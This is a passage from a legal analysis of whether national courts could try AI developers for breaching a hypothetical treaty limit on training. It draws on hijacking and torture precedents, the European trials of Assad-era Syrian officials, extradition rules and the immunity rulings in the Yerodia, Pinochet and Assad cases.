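Under *Yousef*, if Congress has clearly made something a crime, American courts must apply the statute even where it exceeds what international law allows. Wherever judges follow a similar rule, a clear national statute would be enough to convict the engineer, and the home government would have to take its complaint to diplomats or to an international court.

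### How strong the precedents are

Scharf cites several more cases, but most had some feature that a foreign training run would lack. American courts tried Chinese nationals under the hostage-taking statute although China had not then joined the convention. Those defendants had smuggled people into the United States and held them while demanding ransom from relatives living there, so much of the crime took place on American soil. In *Marino-Garcia*, a drug case of the early 1980s, the Honduran and Colombian crews came from states outside the 1958 treaty on the high seas, but their ships were stateless. Omar Rezaq, a Palestinian who hijacked an Egyptian airliner, had no government whose protest Washington would have recognised.

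Lebanon's failure to protest in the Yunis case is also weak evidence of consent. The country was in the middle of a civil war, and Scharf himself thinks the United States would almost certainly have ignored an objection.

In *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, the legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich offers an explanation for the pattern. He argues that states often invoke universal jurisdiction in cases that are not truly universal, because their own interests are at stake. If he is right, governments have used treaties to make prosecutions they already cared about easier, and the record is little evidence about trials of people with no connection to the prosecuting state.

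A recent American torture trial is closer to the Frankfurt case. *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* (Smith, 2026) describes the conviction of a former Gambian soldier, the first non-citizen convicted under the US torture statute. The torture took place in 2006, twelve years before the Gambia ratified the Torture Convention. But by the time of the trial, most lawyers accepted that customary international law allows any state to try torturers, so the prosecution did not have to rely on the treaty alone.

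Scholars remain divided. Jordan Paust, an American law professor, wrote in 1987 that using the hostage-taking convention against people from non-party states was "highly suspect". Malvina Halberstam replied the next year that terrorists often come from states that encourage terrorism, so a treaty limited to the parties' own nationals would miss many of the people it was meant to reach. In 2020, Sekulow and Ash, in *The Issue of ICC Jurisdiction over Nationals of Non-Consenting, Non-Party States*, were still disputing the international lawyer Dapo Akande's defence of the view that treaty jurisdiction can extend to nationals of non-party states.

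Halberstam's argument is clearly persuasive when applied to AI, but a reason to want the power doesn't prove that it exists. No rule clearly forbids Germany from trying the American engineer, and none of these cases clearly allows it. The outcome would depend heavily on how the United States reacted, and it would probably react strongly.

### Whether the crime could become customary

The difficulty would disappear if customary international law made AI development above a limit a crime that any state may try. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice said that a treaty rule can become custom quickly. But states, including those "whose interests are specially affected", must follow the rule extensively and almost uniformly, in the belief that the law requires them to.

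Hijacking shows how slowly a treaty crime can become a universal crime under customary law. Japan claimed universal jurisdiction over hijackers even before the 1970 convention, and by the time of the Yunis appeal the convention had 143 signatories. In 1987 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, listed hijacking as a universal crime in its *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law. But the court in *Yousef* refused to rely on that list, which it saw as a proposal to expand the law. Sources still differ. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law includes hijacking among the universal crimes, but the African and European experts who reported in 2009 did not count it among those that custom clearly covers.

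Torture was recognised as a crime of universal jurisdiction more quickly. The convention against it dates from 1984. The *Restatement* of 1987 did not list torture among such crimes, but the experts of 2009 did, and so does the current *Restatement*, as quoted in Open Casebook's *United States v. Yunis*. Recognition still took roughly 25 years, even though almost every government already condemned torture in public and despite many practising it.

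Some scholars believe in "instant" custom, which can form as soon as states agree on a rule. As Morris notes, in Bin Cheng's version this custom binds only the states that share the agreement, so it would not help against a state that had stayed out.

*The Concept of Universal Crimes in International Law* (Einarsen, 2012) lists 150 types of crime, some already punishable under international law and others that may become so. An AI development crime would have to start in the second group. Moving to the first would probably take decades, and any particular limit on training compute is likely to be obsolete before then.

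### When the conduct is lawful where it happens

The engineer in Texas could also complain that the training run was legal where it took place, which a hijacker could never say. Scharf writes that under the ban on retroactive punishment, as it applies to the International Criminal Court, an act must have been a crime under either international law or the law of the place where it was committed. Unless customary international law had changed, the training run would be a crime under neither, except in the sense that other states had agreed among themselves to treat it as one.

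American courts have required fairly little notice when the conduct is obviously criminal. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Epskamp*, the defendant argued that he could be convicted only if he knew the aircraft in his drug case was American-owned or American-registered, but the court upheld his conviction. An engineer with a government licence, unlike a drug trafficker, can credibly claim to be surprised by an arrest. Under *Yousef*, due process also requires enough of a connection between the defendant and the United States to keep the trial from being arbitrary or unfair. The planned attacks on American airliners were clearly enough in that case. A defence lawyer in Frankfurt would surely make a similar argument, even though German courts do not apply the American constitution.

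An AI engineer would probably know about a famous treaty, so a better objection than lack of notice is that a foreign law was governing work at home. One answer draws on a distinction in the Nautilus Institute's *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law*, a report by the law professor Anthony Colangelo. A state normally needs some link to the case before it applies its own law abroad, but it may need none when it enforces an international norm. If the training limit bound everyone, Germany would be enforcing such a norm rather than imposing its own policy on Texas. But a treaty that the United States had rejected could not easily count as a norm that binds Americans.

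The double criminality rule also blocks extradition unless the act is a crime in both countries. A shared treaty offence satisfies the rule between party states, but a request to the United States would fail because the training run would not be a crime under American law. Some countries also refuse to try foreigners for acts abroad that were legal where they took place. A party state with such a rule would have to make an exception for the AI offence.

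The protective principle does not easily solve this problem. The court in *Yousef*, citing its own earlier decisions, noted that the act must also break the law of the country where it happens, if that country has a reasonably developed legal system. A training run licensed by the United States would not meet that condition.

### If the United States or China stays out

A treaty without one of these countries would still cover some of the people who work there or for its companies. If Norway had joined and an American company trained a prohibited model in a data centre there, Norwegian courts would have ordinary territorial jurisdiction over the engineers involved. Germany could use nationality jurisdiction to try a German who worked on a prohibited training run in California. AI laboratories recruit from many countries, so this could deter some of their staff. Neither prosecution would depend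 on the disputed power over people from non-party states.

If the United States and China stayed outside the treaty, the law would not reach an American who trains a model in the United States or a Chinese engineer who does so in China, the people the treaty would most need to reach. Customary international law is unlikely to bind them either. The two countries are the clearest examples of states "specially affected" by a limit on AI training, so their absence would count heavily against any claim that the limit had become general law. Even if it did become customary law, a state that had objected consistently from the beginning could claim to be exempt.

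Both countries have resisted this kind of jurisdiction before and were reportedly among the seven states that voted against the International Criminal Court's treaty in 1998. The United States also proposed to exempt nationals of non-party states for official acts that their governments acknowledged, but the conference rejected the proposal. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably face a similar demand to exempt state-backed laboratories.

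The UN Security Council could bind a state that refused to sign the treaty, as it bound every state with Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Colangelo considers whether that resolution could help build universal jurisdiction over the smuggling of nuclear components. A comparable resolution on AI training could require every country to criminalise the offence and accept trials abroad, but the United States and China could each veto it.

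The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether it covers people from non-party states. Exempting them, as states did for the crime of aggression at the International Criminal Court, would make the treaty easier to accept but would reward countries for staying out. Expressly including them would give national judges clear instructions, though the first such arrest would probably start a dispute with the suspect's government. The drafters could also leave the issue unaddressed, as in the terrorism treaties, which are not limited to nationals of their parties. The first court with such a suspect in custody would then have to decide.

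## What the European prosecutions over Syria achieved

Since 2021, courts in Germany, France and Austria have convicted officials of Bashar al-Assad's government of torture and killing in Syria, where Assad ruled until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. These trials are the best evidence of what national courts can do when no international court will act. Syria never joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred the conflict to it (JURIST, *Germany court sentences Syria doctor for crimes against humanity and war crimes*, 2025). The national courts also avoided the dispute over trying people from non-party states, because customary international law already allowed any state to try torture, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

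| Court and date | Defendants | Main convictions | Sentence | Years from crime to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koblenz, February 2021 | Eyad al-Gharib | Complicity in crimes against humanity | 4½ years | 9 |
| Koblenz, January 2022 | Anwar Raslan | Crimes against humanity, murder | Life | 9 |
| Paris, May 2024 | Ali Mamlouk, Jamil Hassan, Abdel Salam Mahmoud | Complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes | Life, in absentia | 10 |
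| Frankfurt, June 2025 | Alaa M. | Crimes against humanity, war crimes, murder | Life | 13 |
| Vienna, July 2026 | Khaled al-Halabi, Musab Abu Rukbah | Serious bodily harm, sexual coercion; torture (al-Halabi only) | 8 years each | 13 |

### The Koblenz trial

Colonel Anwar Raslan ran interrogations at Branch 251, an intelligence prison in Damascus, from April 2011 to September 2012. He entered Germany in July 2014, according to tünews INTERNATIONAL (2022). Eyad al-Gharib, a much more junior officer, had helped arrest protesters in autumn 2011 and take them to the same branch. Their joint trial opened in April 2020. The court convicted al-Gharib first and sentenced him to four and a half years, according to The Irish Times' *Former Syrian colonel handed life sentence over torture prison role*.

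Raslan's part of the trial lasted another eleven months. *Inside the Raslan Trial #58*, from the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which monitored the hearings, counts 110 days in court and reports that the judges found him guilty of involvement in 27 murders and 4,000 cases of torture. CIJA's *Koblenz Court Issues Verdict in the Case of Anwar Raslan* also lists several counts of rape and sexual assault. The court relied on more than 80 witnesses. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected his appeal in August 2024, according to ABC News' *German court rejects a former Syrian secret police officer's appeal*, making his conviction final almost twelve years after the last of his crimes.

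### The Frankfurt trial

Alaa M., whose surname German privacy law protects, worked as a doctor at a military hospital and a detention centre in Homs, Syria, in 2011 and 2012. He moved to Germany in 2015 and became one of roughly 10,000 Syrian medics who eased staff shortages there, according to The Star's *Germany hands Syrian doctor life for torturing Assad critics* (2025). Arab News' *German court sentences Syrian doctor to life in prison for torture* recounts that police arrested him in the summer of 2020, after some of his victims recognised him in a television documentary about Homs.

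Prosecutors charged him in July 2021. The Frankfurt court refused to hear ten of the cases in the indictment, but the Federal Court of Justice reinstated them, according to TRIAL International, a Swiss organisation that tracks these prosecutions. The trial then took 186 sessions over three and a half years, as reported in L'Orient Today's *Germany hands Syrian doctor life for torturing dissidents*.

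The judges found that he had killed two people and tortured eight more. Over 50 witnesses gave evidence, including several of his former colleagues. He said he was the victim of a conspiracy, and his lawyers announced an appeal. Ten victims is a small number by the standards of the Syrian war, but the trial in Germany lasted longer than Raslan's.

### The Paris convictions in absentia

The French courts pursued more senior officials: Ali Mamlouk, who had directed Syria's National Security Bureau; Jamil Hassan, who had headed Air Force Intelligence; and Abdel Salam Mahmoud, who had run its Damascus branch. The case concerned Patrick Dabbagh and his father Mazen, both French-Syrian nationals, whom Air Force Intelligence agents arrested in November 2013. Neither man was seen again, and in 2018 the Syrian authorities told the family that both had died.

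TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2025* reports that a relative complained to the Paris court in October 2016 and that judges issued arrest warrants two years later. All three defendants were absent from the trial, which ran from May 21 to 24, 2024, and ended in life sentences for complicity in crimes against humanity and in the war crime of extortion.

The trial took four days because no defendant was there to contest the evidence. The judgment put three very senior men on record as criminals and probably restricts where they can travel, but it did not put any of them in prison. The case also did not rely on universal jurisdiction, since the victims were French nationals.

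### The Vienna trial

Austria's first trial over the Assad government's crimes began on June 1, 2026, and ended on July 6. The defendants were Khaled al-Halabi, a former brigadier general who had led intelligence Branch 335 in Raqqa, and Musab Abu Rukbah, who had headed the city's criminal police. *Austrian court convicts high-ranking Syrian regime official* (2026), from ECCHR, a Berlin human rights group that supported victims in the case, describes al-Halabi as the highest-ranking former Syrian official to face arrest and trial in Europe.

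The court found that both men had taken part in "systematic torture organised by the state" between April 2011 and March 2013, according to Justice Info's *A former Syrian intelligence general convicted in Vienna* (2026). It ordered them to pay the victims 130,000 euros in total. Hallam (2026), in *Austrian court convicts 2 former Syrian officials of abuse*, counts 21 victims in al-Halabi's case. The judges did not believe al-Halabi's claim that he had been following orders and could not have resisted without endangering himself.

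Eight years looks lenient beside the life sentences in Germany. The Swiss broadcaster SRF explains in *Zwei Folterer des Assad-Regimes in Wien verurteilt* ("Two torturers of the Assad regime convicted in Vienna", 2026) that prosecutors had to use lesser offences because war crimes and crimes against humanity entered Austrian criminal law only in 2015, after al-Halabi had left Raqqa.

Before reaching Vienna, al-Halabi had sought asylum in France, which did not want him. Austrian prosecutors said that in May 2015 their country's intelligence service secretly agreed with Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, to settle him in Austria. Neumann (2026), in *Syrischer Foltergeneral vor Gericht* ("Syrian torture general on trial"), reports that he had allegedly been a double agent for Israel and that Mossad had assured the Austrians he was not a war criminal. According to Ynet's *Syrian officer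 accused of torture hid in Europe for years*, Mossad agents allegedly drove him across the border and paid for his flat. Al-Halabi told the court that relatives had helped him. In 2023 an Austrian court acquitted the officials suspected of protecting him.

Private researchers eventually found him, partly through a social media photograph of him on a bridge in Budapest. They passed their evidence to the Austrian authorities, who did not bring charges until November 2025, after what ECCHR calls years of delays in the justice system.

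Within weeks of his conviction, Abu Rukbah left Austria while his appeal was pending, and he crossed into Syria on July 29. The court had not considered him a flight risk, because he had lived in Austria for more than a decade and was seeking asylum there with his family. Gall and Hammoud (2026) report in *Syrian convicted in Austria of civil war abuses is detained in Syria* that the court had imposed no travel ban and had let him keep his passport. Dalatey and Burger (2026) report in *Assad-era officer convicted in Austria returns to Syria a free man* that his family held a reception for him, with an invitation announcing his "release from prison". A court spokesperson said that his departure had not broken any Austrian law or order.

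In August, Syrian security forces arrested the Assad-era officer who had fled Austria after his conviction. It was unclear what charges he would face or whether Austria had asked for his return, according to Dalatey (2026), in *Syria arrests Assad-era officer who fled Austria after conviction*. The victims' lawyer noted that the two countries have no extradition treaty. Asyad Almousa, who had testified against him in Vienna, told Gall and Hammoud that the victims were "starting from zero".

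### How many cases there are

The Syrian trials are among the prosecutions that TRIAL International counts each year with five partner organisations. Its review for 2024 reports at least 36 new cases and 27 convictions. FIDH (2025), one of the partners, put the total at 95 cases in 16 countries. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) reports 34 new cases and 23 convictions for 2025, with prosecutions in 20 countries.

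Published totals for 2025 differ. FIDH (2026), in an announcement dated April 23, and REDRESS both give 91 cases. Their partner TRIAL International gives 86 in an almost identical text that it first posted on April 21 and last changed on April 27. TRIAL International most likely corrected the number and its partners kept the old one, so 86 is the better figure.

The number of countries has risen, but total cases, new cases and convictions all fell between 2024 and 2025, whichever total is right. Both announcements nonetheless describe the figures as "increasing year by year". The numbers are too small for one year's fall to mean much, but they show no sign of rapid growth.

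The totals also overstate the use of universal jurisdiction in the strict sense, because the reviews combine it with jurisdiction based on the nationality of the suspect or the victim. TRIAL International says that most cases are universal but doesn't divide the convictions by type, so 27 and 23 are upper limits. The Koblenz, Frankfurt and Vienna trials count as universal jurisdiction, but the Paris trial and the French warrants for Assad himself, which rest on French victims, do not. Several other convictions were of Europeans who had joined the Islamic State group and whom their own countries could try as nationals.

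The 2024 review's jurisdiction labels are not always reliable. It lists a French investigation of the surveillance company Amesys as universal jurisdiction, but the company and its two executives are French, so the case falls under nationality jurisdiction by the review's own definition.

Prosecutions over Syria continue in several countries. The International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) is a UN body that collects and stores evidence of crimes in Syria for courts. Its *Publicly Disclosed Contributions to Justice Outcomes* (2026) lists 45 entries from national courts in nine countries, including warrants and indictments as well as judgments. One of the latest entries is a Dutch judgment of June 15, 2026. ABC News' *Syrian sentenced to 26 years in prison by Dutch court* (2026) reports that the court convicted a Syrian of torturing and raping Assad's opponents in 2013 and 2014.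 Two of the men convicted in Paris, Hassan and Mahmoud, also face an American indictment.

Some prosecutions failed. In 2024 Swedish courts acquitted two Syrians, one of them a former general.

### The trials in Syria

Since April 2026 Syria has held its own trials of senior figures from the Assad years. On August 11 a Damascus court sentenced eight men to death. The only one in court was Atef Najib, Assad's cousin, who had headed a security branch in Daraa when the uprising began there (Connor, 2026, *Syria sentences Bashar Assad to death in absentia*). Assad himself was in Russia, which had given him asylum. The court imposed another death sentence a week later, and on August 24 it sentenced the country's former grand mufti to life in prison.

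In *A Verdict with No Public Record*, Abdulghany (2026) regards the trials as the most important criminal proceedings in Syria's modern history but finds serious faults in them. By November the court had not published its reasoned judgment, so nobody outside the court could check the legal basis of the convictions. The absent defendants also have no right to appeal.

For years, European courts could justify their trials on the grounds that Syria would never prosecute these men. That argument is now weaker, though the death sentences will make European governments reluctant to send suspects back. ECCHR argues that the European trials remain necessary while Syria rebuilds its courts.

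Syria began to prosecute only after its government had fallen. A state that hosted a prohibited training run might likewise prosecute the developers after a change of government, which could take only an election. But murder was a crime in Syria throughout Assad's rule. If the previous government had licensed the training run and the law at the time had allowed it, the new government would have nothing to charge the developers with.

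### Which conditions would hold for AI developers

The Syrian cases depended on an unusual combination of circumstances, some of which governments could reproduce for an AI treaty.

Germany had the necessary law in place before the crimes began. Its code of international crimes dates from 2002 and covers crimes by foreigners abroad, so a court in Koblenz could convict Raslan of crimes against humanity. A Vienna court could not do the same to al-Halabi because Austria had no such law at the time of his alleged crimes. Parties to an AI treaty could meet this condition by amending their criminal codes when they ratify it, which Senegal failed to do with the Torture Convention.

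Raslan, Alaa M. and the two Vienna defendants had also left Syria and settled in Europe, where police could arrest them. The men at the top of the security services stayed in Syria, so the French courts could convict them only in their absence.

AI developers have no similar reason to flee. Someone who runs a prohibited project with government approval can stay at home and be well paid. Some would travel for work, family or holidays, and a few might emigrate after falling out with an employer, but a prosecutor could not count on any particular person entering the country.

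The war in Ukraine is a useful test of how much the presence of suspects matters. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, more than 20 national authorities announced investigations. They had political support, new laws and many refugees to interview as witnesses, but very few Russian suspects. TRIAL International found almost no tangible results by the end of 2024, and the publicly known cases mostly concerned victims from the investigating countries.

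In one exceptional case, Finnish authorities arrested Petrovsky, a former deputy leader of a Russian paramilitary unit, at Helsinki airport in July 2023 because he had entered the country under another name in breach of EU sanctions. He had a residence permit through family ties. Finland's Supreme Court refused to extradite him to Ukraine because of prison conditions, so Finnish prosecutors charged him themselves, and his trial for war crimes began in December 2024. An AI developer would most likely end up in a foreign court in a similar way, through a family visit or a badly planned trip.

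Witnesses would be harder to find in AI cases. More than 80 people gave evidence in the Koblenz case, and twenty survivors testified in Vienna. Most such witnesses were refugees who had suffered at the hands of the accused or in the prisons they ran, and who wanted to be heard. A training run that harms nobody would leave no victims to testify, or to recognise an engineer in a television documentary and call the police.

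The witnesses to a training run would be the people who worked on it. Alaa M.'s former colleagues testified against him in the Frankfurt trial, which is somewhat encouraging. AI employees also change jobs often, and some have publicly criticised their companies. But anyone who knew enough to convict a colleague might also be prosecuted, so treaty members would need to offer them immunity or lighter sentences. The prosecution would need fewer witnesses than in a torture trial, because it would have to prove a single project rather than hundreds of separate assaults.

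Smuggled records are the advantage most likely to carry over to AI cases. A Syrian military photographer, code-named Caesar, left the country with tens of thousands of pictures, many showing people who had died in detention. The Koblenz court used them as evidence. Investigators working with the Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA) also smuggled out large quantities of official documents. Training an AI model produces extensive records too. Companies guard them closely, as Syrian intelligence guarded its own, but an employee could copy the important ones onto a small drive.

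Records alone may not convince a court, however. In one of the Swedish acquittals, the judges gave limited weight to written witness statements that CIJA had taken, partly because the witnesses were not available to answer questions. A log file would face a similar objection if nobody who had worked with the system could explain it in court.

The IIIM would be fairly easy to copy. The UN General Assembly created it in 2016. Russia had blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court, but it could not block the IIIM because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. The IIIM keeps evidence until a national prosecutor has a suspect, and it holds no trials itself. This suits universal jurisdiction, since years may pass before a suspect enters a country that can prosecute them. An AI treaty could set up a similar body and give it the records of the treaty's inspectors. That body would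 start with better evidence than the IIIM did, because Syria's government never let the IIIM into its prisons. But the inspectors would have no records from states that had stayed out of the treaty.

Prosecutors could also start work before they had a suspect. In 2011 Germany opened a structural investigation of Syria, which is an inquiry into a whole situation rather than into particular people. Investigators interviewed refugees and worked out how the security services were organised. When they later learned that someone such as Raslan was in Germany, they already knew what his branch did. For AI, a similar inquiry could establish who ran each large laboratory, who approved its training runs and where its chips were. Much of that information is public or commercially available, so this condition would probably hold in any country willing to pay for specialists.

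Delays in prosecution mattered less for torture than they would for AI. A trial thirteen years after the crime can still mean a great deal to a survivor. One survivor in the Vienna case, whom ECCHR supported, called facing the persecutor in court a victory for the victims' dignity. A limit on AI training, however, is meant to prevent a dangerous system from being built. The Koblenz judgments did not stop torture in Syria, which continued until Assad lost the war, and a judgment on an AI developer in the 2030s would come too late to prevent a model from being trained in 2026.

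Finally, no government that mattered to Germany defended the accused. Germany had little to lose by offending Assad, and Russia's protection didn't extend to officers who had fled to Germany. By contrast, at the end of 2024 TRIAL International knew of only one investigation by a foreign state into international crimes in Gaza, in Belgium, and no state had announced a structural investigation. Several of the countries with the most experience of such cases are allies of Israel.

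Prosecutors might be able to act freely against a developer who worked for an isolated government, or whose own country had disowned the project, but not against someone from a leading American or Chinese laboratory. Al-Halabi's years in Vienna suggest that intelligence services might also protect a developer secretly. Two services were prepared to hide him, a former general from Raqqa, and they would have a much stronger reason to protect an engineer who knew how to build the world's most advanced AI system.

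## Getting defendants into court: presence, extradition and immunity

Unlike the Syrians who had settled in Germany, most AI developers would be abroad when a prosecutor began investigating them. A court then has few ways to bring them to trial. Another state can arrest and extradite the suspect, or the suspect may visit the prosecuting country. Some legal systems also allow a trial in absentia.

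Governments have also used tricks and force. The FBI lured Yunis onto a yacht, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court let prosecutors try a Mexican doctor after men paid by American agents abducted him from his office. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held instead that English judges may stop a trial if the authorities bypassed extradition law to bring the defendant in. A state that kidnapped a rival power's leading AI engineer would face more serious problems than a legal dispute over admissibility.

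### Presence, discretion and trial in absentia

| | Germany | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link needed to open a case | None for crimes in its code of international crimes | Habitual residence for crimes against humanity and war crimes; presence for torture | Presence for torture and war crimes |
| Prosecutors' discretion | May drop the case if the suspect is absent and unlikely to come | Only prosecutors can start the residence-based cases | Broad; war crimes cases also need high-level approval |
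| Trial in absentia | No | Yes, with a new trial after arrest | No, unless the defendant absconds after it starts |

Germany's rule is the most open. Its code of international crimes applies even when the crime has no connection to Germany, and prosecutors can open a case while the suspect is abroad. In 2018, they obtained a warrant for Jamil Hassan while he was still in Syria. Hassan, a Syrian intelligence chief, was later convicted in Paris. But section 153f of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets prosecutors drop such a case if the suspect is not in Germany and is unlikely to come. German courts cannot hold the trial until the defendant appears, so the authorities can only preserve evidence while they wait.

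France has stricter limits on whom it may prosecute, though it is less strict about requiring defendants to attend. It can prosecute crimes against humanity and war crimes with no other link to France only if the suspect habitually lives there. In 2023 the Court of Cassation, France's highest ordinary court, interpreted this rule broadly and accepted the case against a former spokesman for a Syrian armed group who had spent about three months in Marseille as a student. For torture and certain other crimes that treaties oblige France to punish, the suspect only needs to be in the country.

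French courts can convict defendants in their absence, as the Paris court did with Hassan and two other Syrian officials. If the police later catch the convicted person, the judgment normally lapses and the court holds a new trial. The case still needs a link to France when it begins. Ely Ould Dah, a Mauritanian captain accused of torturing prisoners in his own country, was on a military course in France when police arrested him in 1999. He fled while under judicial supervision, and in 2005 a court in Nîmes sentenced him to ten years in prison. The case could continue without him because he had been in France when it began.

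United States courts can try a suspect for torture, and since 2023 for war crimes, based on the suspect's presence alone. Smith reports that Correa, the Gambian convicted of torture in 2025, had no other link to the country. Smith also reports that in 2024 Denmark extended its jurisdiction to anyone present on its territory.

No state has such rules for an AI development crime, so each legislature would have to decide where the new offence belongs. If France added it to its list of treaty crimes, the suspect's presence in the country would be enough, and an engineer changing planes in Paris could face arrest. But if France placed it beside crimes against humanity, the suspect would have to be habitually resident there, so the engineer could not be arrested on that basis. Germany's Criminal Code already covers acts abroad that a treaty obliges the country to prosecute, so the offence would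 not need to be added to the code of international crimes. German prosecutors could still drop many cases about conduct abroad.

Trials in absentia would be a poor remedy for developers' absence, since a convicted developer could stay in their home country and start another training run.

### Why states rarely extradite their own nationals

The German constitution forbids extraditing Germans except to another EU country or an international court. France refuses to extradite anyone who was French at the time of the offence, and China's extradition law also protects Chinese nationals. Governments defend these rules by saying that a state owes its citizens protection and should not leave them to foreign judges. Countries such as France and Germany can refuse extradition without ruling out a trial, because their own courts can try nationals for many crimes committed abroad. Britain and the United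 States, whose criminal law traditionally did not cover crimes committed abroad, have been more willing to extradite their citizens, since otherwise nobody might try them.

Under a treaty duty to prosecute or extradite, a state can refuse to extradite its own nationals if it prosecutes them itself, but the duty does not bind states outside the treaty. The United States extradites its citizens, though not for conduct that is legal under US law, and China could refuse to extradite a defendant solely because he or she is a Chinese national.

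Prosecutors would do better to ask a third country to hand over the suspect. If Germany and Portugal were both parties, Portuguese police could arrest an American engineer on holiday in Lisbon and send him to Germany. Within the EU, the European Arrest Warrant makes such transfers fairly quick and usually covers a state's own nationals. An engineer wanted in one member state would therefore risk arrest in any other that had also made the conduct a crime.

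### The warrant for a Congolese minister

Some defendants are immune even in police custody. Personal immunity protects a few sitting leaders completely, while functional immunity protects any official, serving or former, for official acts. The International Law Commission's *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2025) treats immunity as a procedural barrier that stops a foreign court from acting, so immunity does not make a defendant innocent.

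The leading case on personal immunity began on April 11, 2000, when a Belgian investigating judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judge accused him of inciting violence against Tutsis in speeches in 1998. Yerodia was not in Belgium, and none of the victims were Belgian.

In February 2002 the International Court of Justice held, by thirteen votes to three, that the warrant for the foreign minister broke international law even though nobody had arrested him. The judges reasoned that a foreign minister must be able to travel for work without fear of arrest, and they found no customary exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity. They added that immunity does not mean impunity, because a minister's own country can prosecute or waive the immunity, certain international courts can try the minister, and foreign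 courts can act after the minister leaves office. But for conduct during the term of office, the judges mentioned foreign trials only for private acts, which left it unclear whether foreign courts could try a former minister for official crimes.

The court did not rule on universal jurisdiction because the Congo had stopped contesting it, but individual judges gave their views on whether a state may pursue someone who has never entered its territory. Guillaume wrote that international law does not recognise universal jurisdiction over absent suspects, and Judges Ranjeva and Rezek also opposed it. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal found little state practice supporting it but no rule against it. They would allow it for the most heinous crimes if the prosecutor was independent, respected immunities and first offered the case to the suspect's home state. Christine Van den Wyngaert, the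 judge Belgium appointed for the case, saw no prohibition at all.

The joint opinion's conditions would be hard to apply to an AI development crime, even if judges accepted it as heinous. Offering the case to the defendant's home state makes sense if that state has banned the training run, but it is only a formality if the state ordered it.

Lawyers have since argued about who has personal immunity. The 2002 judgment referred to high office-holders "such as" heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, which suggests that other offices may also qualify. The International Law Commission considered this wording but limited personal immunity to those three offices. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice found no grounds for personal immunity for Djibouti's attorney general or its head of national security.

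National courts disagree about whether personal immunity extends beyond heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. In 2004 a London magistrate granted it to Israel's defence minister, Shaul Mofaz. The next year the same court granted it to China's commerce minister, Bo Xilai, largely because he was on a special mission, an official visit with its own rules on immunity. But in 2015 the French Court of Cassation refused it to a vice-president responsible for defence because he held none of those three offices. A technology minister would therefore have an arguable claim to immunity in some countries, but the claim would probably fail in France.

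### How the torture treaty defeated Pinochet's immunity

Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990. British police arrested him in London on October 16, 1998, on a Spanish warrant. As a former head of state he no longer had personal immunity, so the dispute was about whether he had functional immunity for what he had done in office.

On March 24, 1999, the House of Lords held by six to one that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former head of state, had no immunity for torture committed after the Torture Convention bound Chile, Spain and Britain. The convention defines torture as an act in which a public official takes part or acquiesces. If former officials kept their immunity, states could hardly ever use the convention against the people it was written for. Several judges concluded that the three countries could not have joined the convention and still expected former officials to be immune.

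The ruling excluded most of Spain's charges, partly because torture committed abroad had become a crime in British law only in September 1988. The British home secretary sent Pinochet back to Chile in March 2000 on health grounds, and no court tried him on the Spanish charges.

An AI treaty could not rely on the same reasoning. The Torture Convention defines torture as requiring official involvement, but a private company can train a prohibited model on its own. An AI treaty would still have plenty of defendants if every official kept immunity, so a judge would have no strong reason to infer that states had waived it by signing. Lord Goff, who dissented, thought that even the Torture Convention needed an express waiver. Drafters of an AI treaty would be wise to include one.

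### The French ruling on Assad

A recent French case tested whether personal immunity has any exceptions. French judges opened an investigation in April 2021 into the Syrian government's chemical attacks of August 2013, according to FIDH's *Q&A on the 4 July 2025 hearing before the Plenary Assembly* (2025). In November 2023, they issued a warrant for Bashar al-Assad, who was still president. A Paris appeal court upheld the warrant on June 26, 2024, and the prosecutor-general appealed, according to the Court of Cassation's *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025).

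Assad had lost power by the time of that ruling, but the court still annulled the warrant. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 25 juillet 2025* (2025) explains that judges must assess a warrant by the facts on the day it was issued. Assad was then in office, and the court found no exception to immunity for a sitting head of state accused of crimes against humanity or war crimes. It also held that France could not remove his immunity by ceasing to recognise his government. JURIST's *France court overturns arrest warrant against former Syria president Bashar Al-Assad* reports that the court rejected the argument that such crimes fall outside a head of state's functions.

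The International Commission of Jurists' *Un pas en avant, un pas en arrière* (2025) ("One step forward, one step back") quotes one of its commissioners, Mazen Darwish, calling the decision an affront to the victims. Opinio Juris' *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity* (2025) criticizes it on legal grounds, faulting the judges for ignoring evidence from the Second World War. The court's reporting judge had set aside the crimes of that war and found no foreign supreme court that had limited personal immunity for international crimes. The omission deserves criticism, but it probably did not change the result. Even counsel for the victims told the court that no change in state practice on personal immunity had been identified, according to the oral arguments published by the Open Society Justice Initiative (2025).

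The ruling did not protect Assad for long. AP's *France’s highest court upholds some of Bashar Assad’s legal protections* (2025) notes that the court expressly allowed new warrants now that he was out of office. On July 29, four days after the ruling, French judges signed one for the chemical attacks. On the day it annulled the old warrant, the court also ruled against Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, holding that functional immunity does not cover genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Assad therefore has neither personal nor functional immunity in France for those crimes, though he remains in Russia.

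A prosecutor could likewise wait until a president who had ordered a prohibited training run left office, then bring charges, but only if functional immunity also had an exception for that offence.

### Germany's reform and the Commission's nine crimes

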